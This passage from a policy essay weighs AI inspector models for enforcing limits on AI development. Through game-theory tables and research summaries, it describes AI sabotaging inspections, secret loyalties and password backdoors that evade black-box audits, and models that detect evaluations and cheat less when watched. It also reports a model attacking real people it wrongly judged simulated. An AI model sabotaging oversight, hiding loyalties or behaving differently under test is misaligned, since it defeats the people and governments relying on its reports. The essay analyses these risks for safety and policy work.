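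Precautions can widen the sweet spot, and AI can help with them. It can make software more secure and help develop faster diagnostic tests and vaccines against an engineered disease. The resulting strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible and do as much safety work as possible before moving on. Developers could stay there by pausing at a chosen capability level or slowing down, as in Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

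Carlsmith has three worries about this strategy. AI may already be able to take over by the time it is useful enough. If there is a stage when AI is useful enough but can't yet take over, frontier AI may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Or people may have enough time but be unable to get the useful work out of the AI.

Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would help generate and criticise research ideas well before it could double the pace of AI research, and that by the time it could do that, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Events so far fit his prediction. Claude agents were already doing useful alignment research by the time METR judged that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and AI had not disempowered anyone. Some useful work therefore comes before the danger threshold. But Carlsmith's standard is radical improvement, and the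 hardest restraint tasks may require more than AI can yet do.

### How long it might last

How long AI stays useful but not yet dangerous depends on the order in which it crosses three thresholds. On an illustrative scale of capability, AI might become useful for a certain restraint task at 3, automate AI research at 4 and become dangerous at 6. If frontier capability rises by one unit every four months, AI takes 12 months to go from 3 to 6.

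Automated research would shorten it. If progress triples in speed after 4, the first unit still takes four months, but the remaining two take only 1.3 months each. The whole range then lasts about 6.7 months. In general, when the useful threshold *U* comes before automated research at *R*, and *R* comes before danger at *D*, the length is

*T* = (*R* − *U*) / *v* + (*D* − *R*) / (*a* × *v*)

where *v* is the original speed and *a* is how many times faster progress becomes. The table shows what happens when the thresholds move, with progress always tripling once AI automates research.

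| Situation | Useful | Automated research | Dangerous | Length of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6.7 months |
| Research automated only after AI is dangerous | 3 | 7 | 6 | 12 months |
| Research automated before AI is useful | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 months |
| AI useful one unit earlier | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10.7 months |
| Precautions raise the danger threshold by one unit | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 months |
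| AI useful just as it becomes dangerous | 6 | 4 | 6 | None |
| AI dangerous before it is useful | 7 | 4 | 6 | None, as danger comes 1.3 months earlier |

Making AI useful one unit earlier adds four months, whereas raising the danger threshold by one unit adds only 1.3, because progress is already fast by then. In this example, making AI useful one unit earlier is the better use of effort unless the same effort could raise the danger threshold by more than three units. If progress became ten times as fast after level 4, the original range would shrink to 4.8 months. No acceleration could cut it below four months, because the first unit comes before automation. If AI automates research before it becomes useful for restraint, a sudden acceleration could shorten the whole range, with no such minimum.

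The example measures the fastest developer's progress. If that developer stops just short of 6 and a rival is one unit behind, the rival reaches 6 1.3 months later. A careful company acting alone can therefore extend the range by only 1.3 months, which is a small example of Yudkowsky's point about Facebook.

Nobody knows the real values. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, imagined society learning that it had 6, 12 or 18 months between the automation of AI research and radical superintelligence. Ten or more years of ordinary progress might happen in one or two. Her window is longer than the 2.7 months the example allows between automation and danger, but AI could become dangerous well before it is superintelligent. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (2026) raises the possibility of jumps as large as Claude Mythos's in cybersecurity every week or even every day.

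At such a pace, it would be hard for developers to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* identifies this as the difficulty for plans to bootstrap a defence against misaligned AI. Christiano doubts that AI will leap from doing research by itself to being much more competent than people without anyone noticing. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hide their abilities, so slightly less capable systems should reveal what is coming.

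Governments would also have to notice that AI development was speeding up. Cotra wants AI companies to publish their best internal test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, instead of waiting for a product launch. She would also like to know how many of their code changes AI both writes and reviews, since development can't become extremely fast while people still do this work. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come very late.

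### Getting the work out of the AI

Carlsmith's remaining worry has two main sources. People may be unable to judge whether an AI is doing a task well, and then they can't train it properly or rely on the result. The AI may also be able to do the task well but deliberately do it badly.

Cotra argues that sabotage is a problem well beyond alignment research, where people would be asking an untrustworthy AI how to make AI trustworthy. An AI that wanted power would also have reason to weaken defences against biological weapons, in case it wanted to threaten people with one. It would have reason to do poor work on tools that help people reason together, because clearer thinking might lead them to suspect it. The same logic applies to limits on AI development. An AI that hoped to see more powerful systems that shared its goals might overlook a covert project building them, but it might readily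 report a project whose systems would have different goals.

Christiano is fairly confident that people could check much of what AI produces, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify work than to create it. This holds when an inspector model reports missing chips, since someone can go and look for them, but much less when it reports that a laboratory has no violations, since the only way to confirm that is to repeat the search. Planting violations to test the model would not show that its reports can be trusted, because a model sabotaging the inspection could, if it recognised the planted violations, report them all and omit only the real ones. A second model from a different developer would help, unless both models tended to miss the same violations or had the same incentive to report falsely.

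This checking takes time, and the range may last only months. According to Cotra, checking everything slows the work down, but people who stop checking may give AI the power to take over. In the original example, if governments needed three months of testing before they would rely on an inspector model, they would have 3.7 months left to use it.

Companies would also have to assign their AI systems to the work. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe, but none has committed a specific share of its AI labour. The leading company would have a selfish reason to keep that share small, because slowing down could let a competitor catch up. If it gave a tenth of a constant supply of AI labour to protective work for 6.7 months, that would equal about 20 days of all its AI labour, divided among restraint, alignment research and defences against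 cyberattacks and disease.

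## Whether building these systems speeds up the race

Building AI for restraint could make the race worse (premise 3) in four ways. The engineers could learn things that help someone build more capable AI, the project could draw more money into the field, rivals could fear what the system might do to them, and a developer that wanted to race anyway could use restraint as an excuse. The danger varies greatly between tools. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images should alarm few people and teach capabilities researchers almost nothing, but an AI that can break into those data centres might alarm many people and help capabilities researchers.

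### Spillover and investment

The main reply to the worry about acceleration is in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which argues that tools such as automated negotiators are peripheral to core AI progress and so could change its speed only indirectly. Excitement about them might attract investment and speed AI up, but they would also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small compared with the benefits of a well-chosen tool.

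This is convincing for tools that engineers can make by adding data, instructions and software to an existing model. An AI mediator needs records of past negotiations and a way to keep secrets, neither of which helps train a more powerful model. The same is largely true of tools that search trade records or draft treaties.

Forethought makes an exception for automated research, because automating research in one area may help automate it in another. An inspector model that can tell permitted AI research from forbidden research seems to fall under this exception. Training it would require realistic research problems and reliable ways to judge the answers, which developers also need to build an automated AI researcher. For tools like this, Forethought advises weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against having less time to prepare for advanced AI.

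A model by the economist Li Gan gives a rough estimate of how much building these systems could speed up the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, when half of all computing power goes to capabilities research. Each additional percentage point shortens it by 0.11 months, or about three days. If developers took 1% of their computing power away from customers and used it to build an inspector model, dangerous AI would arrive only about three days sooner, even if everything they learned were as useful as ordinary capabilities research. If they took the computing power from capabilities research instead, the project would speed AI up only if it taught them more than the research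 it replaced.

The 18-month figure is an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Computing power is also a poor measure of an idea's value, since a method for weak-to-strong supervision could help capabilities researchers far more than the computing time behind it would suggest. However, companies already spend heavily on automating AI research, so they would probably find many of the same methods without a restraint project.

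Publishing the methods might slow the race. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none can get ahead. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and covert projects can also read what they publish.

Fear may bring in more money than excitement does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives and defence contractors warned officials that China might win. Over the same period, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may not have caused the increase, but they show the risk that a government might respond to a demonstration of a powerful system by buying one, even if the demonstration was meant to persuade it to limit AI.

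### Plans to shut rivals down

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues that a developer makes the world more dangerous merely by intending to carry out a pivotal act that shuts down all other AI projects. The developer might plan to hack into its competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threaten to do either.

Competitors would find out, for instance when employees changed jobs. They would believe that only one developer could survive the race, and would take more risks to win it. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. The developer would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Such people would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and, as the team grew, to trust each other. Once they had a working system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could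 stop them.

Critch thinks AI developers should not be the ones planning to build this capability, though he does not object to the capability itself, which his "AI immune system" would also have. A developer could instead show neutral, influential outsiders what its AI can do, so that they help bring in regulation. One reader replied that calling this the United Nations' job is no use without a way to make the United Nations care. That is a fair objection to relying on regulation, but the forceful plan is still just as provocative.

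A better reason to discount Critch's argument is that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to race, so a competitor's hostile plan might not speed them up much. But when the competitors are nuclear powers, such a plan also adds the fear of an attack.

Patell and Guest examine the most extreme version of this fear, in which a foreign government believes that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten its country's survival. Such a government might consider a preventive attack, and it might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up. An American promise to use the system only against forbidden projects would be hard to believe, because a country's behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act with far more power, and its next leaders may have different aims. Leaving the system with a private company might not reassure the foreign government either. After Google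 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to American state power.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure whether AI can give such an advantage, or whether the United States would abuse it. These rivals may need only modest reassurance. A government that wants to reassure them should therefore begin with tools for monitoring and negotiation, which they have less reason to fear than tools for cyber sabotage.

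### How confident each side must be

In Carlsmith's example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, the risk of extinction is 50% if country A builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To hold back, A must be confident enough that its rival will hold back too. How confident depends on how much A values each outcome, which Carlsmith leaves open.

Suppose that A values a world order it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.7, one led by its rival at 0.3, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first. These values are assumptions added to the example, and Carlsmith's percentages are also invented. A's expected results are as follows.

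| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| A rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.31 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is holding back, A does better by holding back when

0.63*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*) > 0.50*p* + 0.31(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 0.19/0.32, or about 59%. If both countries are only 50% confident in each other, both rush, although each would do about twice as well if they both held back.

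The required confidence is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| A shared order is worth 0.8 | 46% |
| A shared order is worth 0.6 | 83% |
| A shared order is worth 0.5 | Rushing always pays |
| A thinks its own AI carries a 40% risk | 89% |
| A thinks its own AI carries a 30% risk | Rushing always pays |
| A has an 80% chance of winning if both rush | 70% |
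| If both rush, both AI systems get built and each can fail independently | 7% |

Where rushing is always A's better choice, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence that the rival is holding back will not change A's decision. This happens if A thinks its own AI is only moderately dangerous, or if it cares a lot about leading. In the last row, two independent chances of failure raise the risk of extinction to 80% when both countries rush. A then gains almost nothing by rushing if its rival rushes too, so A needs hardly any trust to hold back. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, and adds that with slightly worse odds both countries would hold back whatever they expected of each other.

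The row with an 80% chance of winning shows a risk for restraint projects. If A's work on an inspector model also gives it a lead, A itself will need more assurance before it stops.

The project also affects what the rival believes. Suppose the rival sees the game the same way and is 70% confident that A is holding back. It then discovers that A has begun a huge training run, which A says is for an inspector model. The rival assumes that a country secretly racing would certainly have such a run, while a country holding back would have one half of the time. By Bayes's rule, its confidence falls to

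(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 54%

This is below 59%, so the rival rushes. If A foresees this, it will rush too.

Verification can reverse the effect. Suppose A lets inspectors examine the training run, and an honest project always passes while a disguised capabilities project passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the rival's confidence rises from 54% to about 80%, which is high enough for it to hold back. These probabilities are invented, but the direction of each change does not depend on them. A project lowers the rival's confidence if racing countries are more likely than others to run it. This is strongly true of a secret training run at the frontier, but not of a project to build a satellite-image classifier.

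Carlsmith points out that distrust can also be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes the other will rush gives the other a reason to rush. Transformer reports an example from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the American government published an AI plan whose first line declared a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

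*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much bleaker model, in which the players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. Everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting the rival move first. The risk nearly cancels out in Carlsmith's example too if the rival is certain to rush, because A then chooses between a 50% risk and a 60% one. It matters much more if the rival may hold back, because it is then possible that nobody builds the dangerous system. Which model fits better depends largely on whether mutual restraint is realistic, and verification can help make it so.

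### When information makes a race more dangerous

Monitoring could also make rivals less careful by revealing how capable their competitors are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is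 large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds a risk of *ε* to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. These effects balance when

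*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* equal to 2, this gives complete safety and no risk of disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level. It will prefer to let the leader win if *s* − *Δ* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value it puts on the leader's winning. The leader can therefore choose any level up to

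*s* = *Δ* / *e*

without tempting the other team to overtake. If the teams are almost level, the leader can afford almost no precautions.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
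| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A monitoring model that showed two hostile governments they were nearly tied could lead both to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to keep their knowledge secret in some situations, though they acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

However, most of the increase in the first row comes from teams learning their own capability, which they can do without an inspector. The model dates from 2013, when AI researchers could reasonably be described as almost ignorant of their own position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their AI systems constantly, so the effect of monitoring is closer to the difference between the last two columns, which is a rise from 33% to 42% in the first row but a fall from 78% to 67% in the third.

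The result also depends on the teams being unable to cooperate. They all choose their level of safety once, at the same time, and cannot pause, make an agreement or punish a cheat. They learn about each other's capabilities but not each other's precautions. The model therefore leaves out the kind of information that an inspection would provide if it confirmed a rival was keeping to a limit.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get nearly the opposite result by letting competitors respond to each other. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, while going only as fast as safety research allows is stable if it is high. In between, either outcome can last,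 and a firm will hold back if it expects the other to race as soon as it sees cheating.

That threat works only if the cheating comes to light quickly. A firm that secretly races at full speed until its rival notices gains a lead of

*L* × (1 − *g*)

where *L* is the delay before the rival finds out and *g* is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a six-month delay gives the cheat a lead worth three months of full-speed work. A one-month delay gives it about two weeks. For intermediate risks, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside companies and track AI systems before their release. Where the risk of disaster is low enough, though, no amount of monitoring will stop the firms from racing.

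People playing a simplified race game behaved in ways that fit parts of both models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A developer might therefore become more cautious on learning that a rival is behaving safely, but less cautious on learning that the rival is ahead.

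An inspector model could confirm that a laboratory is within the agreed limits without revealing what it has achieved. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) attributes to Coe and Vaynman the more general point that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector model would reduce this problem too. Keeping achievements secret is easiest when an agreement limits the number of chips or the size of training runs. If it limits capability, a report that a rival is just within the limit also reveals how advanced that rival's systems are.

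### The record of laboratories founded for safety

Some frontier AI companies began partly as attempts to make AI safer, and their history is the closest real test of whether a protective project can avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. According to Transformer, co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official later concluded that the warning was only a sales pitch. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers alarmed by how fast the company was moving left to found Anthropic, which became one of its main competitors.

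Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends that decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety research and responsible practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but acknowledges that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

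The dispute is therefore mostly about how much Anthropic sped up AI development and whether the benefits were worth it. Amodei believes the company's record supports the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a boom anyway. Anthropic's decision is evidence of its sincerity, but the boom shows how little one company can achieve by holding back.

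Gan's model supports the same point. Three competing labs pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, but a common limit on capabilities research would stretch it to 69 months. If only one lab keeps to that limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the reduction in risk is much smaller. The model also suggests a drawback to founding another lab, since each lab generally races harder when it has more competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams also mean more risk in most cases. In the table above, the risk when all capabilities are known rises from 42% for two teams to 67% for five. Neither model includes a lab's influence on how other companies behave, which Amodei claims is Anthropic's main benefit.

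There is some evidence of that influence. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower development and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for similar steps across the industry. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't limit speed. In his model, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, whereas a common limit on capabilities research lowers it to 4%. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. It suggests that companies could make real safety commitments and still be in a very dangerous race.

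A safety purpose, sincere or not, can also become a reason to go faster. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei has long supported restricting China's access to advanced chips. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked how this fitted with his earlier warnings about racing, he said that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he was worried about an evenly matched United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives him some support, since the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. But a country has to race to gain that lead, and its rival will probably race to close it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that fierce competition moves people and AI systems from safety research to capabilities work.

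Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown might have protected its commercial position. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and senior figures at competing companies have also asked for help to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement by AI company employees, which says that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

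Nobody can know what would have happened without these laboratories. Google and others might have built similar systems a little later, with fewer safety practices to copy. But good intentions did not keep the laboratories out of the race. They needed frontier models to do their research, attract staff and influence other companies, and they sold those models to pay for the next ones. The builder of a treaty mediator could avoid this by using a model that somebody else had already trained. If an inspector model had to match the best AI in the world, its builder would need the same chips and researchers as the companies it inspected, and would have to find the money to replace the model each time those companies improved their own.

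## Who could build an AI that rivals would trust

Even if a builder has enough chips and money, rivals might all refuse to accept its inspector model (premise 4). They might accept it if they could check it themselves. A lot therefore depends on what a suspicious government can find out about a model it did not train.

### Four kinds of trust

Suppose the United States offers China an AI model to inspect laboratories in both countries. Chinese officials would have to believe that the model catches violations without reporting false ones, and that it has no hidden loyalty, such as a tendency to overlook American violations. They would also have to believe that it will not leak what it reads in Chinese laboratories, and that it will stay available for as long as the agreement lasts, even if the United States wants to switch it off.

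Each kind of trust needs its own evidence. Officials can measure competence by planting violations and checking how many the model catches. They can prevent most leaks by controlling the computer that the model runs on. Availability depends on the law and on who holds copies of the model. Hidden loyalty is the hardest to rule out, because a disloyal model can behave perfectly until a case arises where its loyalty matters.

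Officials could refuse over a serious doubt about any one of the four. If they were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, they would be only about 66% sure of all four. Competence can make disloyalty more dangerous, because governments would rely more on a model with an excellent record.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, which give an idea of how far off such trust is. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends that leading companies reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. Auditors need level 4 to rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

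Brundage and colleagues wrote with customers, insurers and regulators in mind. A government that suspects the builder of working for an enemy would presumably want level 4.

### Hidden loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the danger of an AI with a secret loyalty, which appears to work normally while covertly advancing the interests of a particular person or group. They worried mainly about a few people seizing power in their own country. For instance, the head of an AI company might have its AI researchers build a loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to the generation after that and eventually to AI systems used by the armed forces.

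The government that built an inspector model could corrupt it in the same way, and so could an employee, a foreign spy, or an AI system that helped train it. An honest builder might therefore offer its rival a disloyal model without knowing it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models with a limited form of secret loyalty and tried to detect it. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the user held no such views, and in at most one in 100 when the politician was someone else.

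The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five techniques, such as asking outright about hidden loyalties or writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. None worked unless the auditors knew which politician the model served, even if they knew which kind of user triggered the loyalty. When they did know the politician, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and many others still failed every time.

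A success rate of 17% is still useful, because thirty independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success, and these techniques never produced a false alarm on the ordinary Qwen models. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with many more innocent ones, no technique worked in more than about 3% of attempts, even though the loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it.

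Auditors of an inspector model would start with an advantage because they would know which bias to look for. If the United States built the model, the obvious worry is that it would be too lenient toward American laboratories. Chinese auditors could test for this by giving the model two sets of records that contain the same violation and differ only in which country committed it. If the model flagged only the Chinese version, the auditors would have evidence of the bias.

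A careful saboteur could defeat this test with a password. It could train an inspector to ignore any record that contained a certain string of letters, and then put that string into its own records. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor of this kind, in which a fixed phrase sets off a fixed response. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. Auditors could not try every possible password, because there are about 209 billion strings of just eight lower-case letters. They could have a second model reword every record before the inspector read it, which would destroy many passwords but also some of the evidence.

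Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 conversations drawn at random from each training set. In the most diluted set, about 3% of the conversations were poisoned. Haiku gave three conversations from that set its highest level of concern. One of the three was poisoned, and one correct flag is enough to start an investigation.

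Poisoned documents are harder to find when they are rarer. Earlier work that Lamerton and Roger cite found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were hidden among 100 million documents, and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have 100,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that would take about nine people a year. Two governments could easily pay for this, since they would need to do it only once per model. But the reviewers might still miss the poison, because researchers have found ways to pass on hidden traits through data that look harmless.

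Tools that examine a model's internal activity might do better, and simple ones have detected some planted backdoors. Either method requires the builder to hand over the model's parameters or its training data. A rival that can only send questions to a model on the builder's computers is unlikely to find a well-hidden loyalty.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models often suspect that they are being audited, which further weakens audits of behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving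 AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

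One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same sentence reduced its predecessor's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

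If an inspector model can recognise tests, a clean result may be weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalty. As a rough illustration, suppose a government sees a 10% chance that the model has one, and that a test would expose it 90% of the time if the model did not recognise the test. A clean result would then lower the chance to about 1%. But if a disloyal model recognised 96% of tests and behaved well in all of those, a clean result would lower the chance only to 9.7%. This is a pessimistic use of the AISI's figure, since a model that considers the possibility of a test may not change its behaviour. If the model failed to recognise a random 4% of tests, 100 clean results would lower the chance to about 0.3%. But tests from the same designers probably share the same giveaways, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

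Choosing a Chinese model would not avoid the problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as simulated, can be worse. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies. An inspector model that made this mistake might dismiss a real violation as an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence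 against a model even if it thought the situation was simulated.

An inspector model should be easier to test fairly than a general assistant, because it only reads records in a controlled setting. Each government could add one violation to a day's real records from its own laboratories, then give them to the model in the same format and on the same computer as any other day's. The model would then have few clues, apart from the violation itself, that it was being tested.

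### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

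The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026), so the models were unavailable for about 19 days.

An international inspectorate that relied on either model would have lost access overnight, because much of its staff would be foreign nationals. Nineteen days is long enough for about 1,200 H100s to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A government that wanted to cheat, or merely expected a crisis, could find a security reason to withdraw an inspector model run by a domestic company.

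Anthropic's older models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its latest model apart from the two in the order (Fortune, 2026). An inspector built on a model some way behind the frontier may therefore be more dependable, since governments have less reason to restrict it.

Two governments could protect themselves by each keeping a full copy of the AI inspector on computers in its own country. But someone must also be able to stop the AI if it turns out to be disloyal or dangerous. One solution would be to let either government suspend it at once, as long as human inspectors immediately take over, so that a government that was cheating would gain very little by suspending it.

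### Comparing the builders

The table compares six possible builders.

| Builder | Competence | Hidden loyalty | Secrets | Availability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | High, if it is a frontier developer | Rivals suspect the company and its government | Competitors fear for their methods | Its home government can withdraw the model | Strengthens a private company |
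| One state | High, if it can use its companies' work | The rival's main fear | The rival expects spying | Lasts until relations worsen | High, above all if the AI also enforces limits |
| A joint project of two rivals | High, if both send good people | Each can watch the other, but other countries can't | Each learns some of the other's methods | Good, if each keeps a copy | Very high if it replaces all other projects |
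| An international body | Low, unless it does frontier research | Staff may serve their own governments | Staff may leak | Depends on members for money and chips | High if it controls frontier AI |
| An open-weight model with a published training record | Usually behind the frontier, and cheats can practise on it | Easiest to check | Depends on who controls the computer | Best, as anyone can keep a copy | Low, but anyone can misuse it |
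| Separate inspectors, one from each side | As good as each side's own AI | Each side trusts its own | Needs strict limits on what each reports | Good, unless the host shuts them out | Low between the two, but other countries depend on them |

A rival would distrust a company's model almost as much as one built by the company's home government, because it would assume that the government can give the company secret orders. Allies might accept a model from either, but a rival would probably want to keep its own copy and examine how the builder trained it.

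A joint project helps with loyalty because engineers from each side can watch what the others put into the model. It helps less with competence if each side withholds its best methods. Carlsmith is most concerned about such a project growing into a single centre for all frontier AI development, which would put great power in few hands. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power. As safeguards, Carlsmith mentions dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting expiry dates, and Baker and colleagues suggest that any tool that can also enforce limits should need several parties' approval before it acts.

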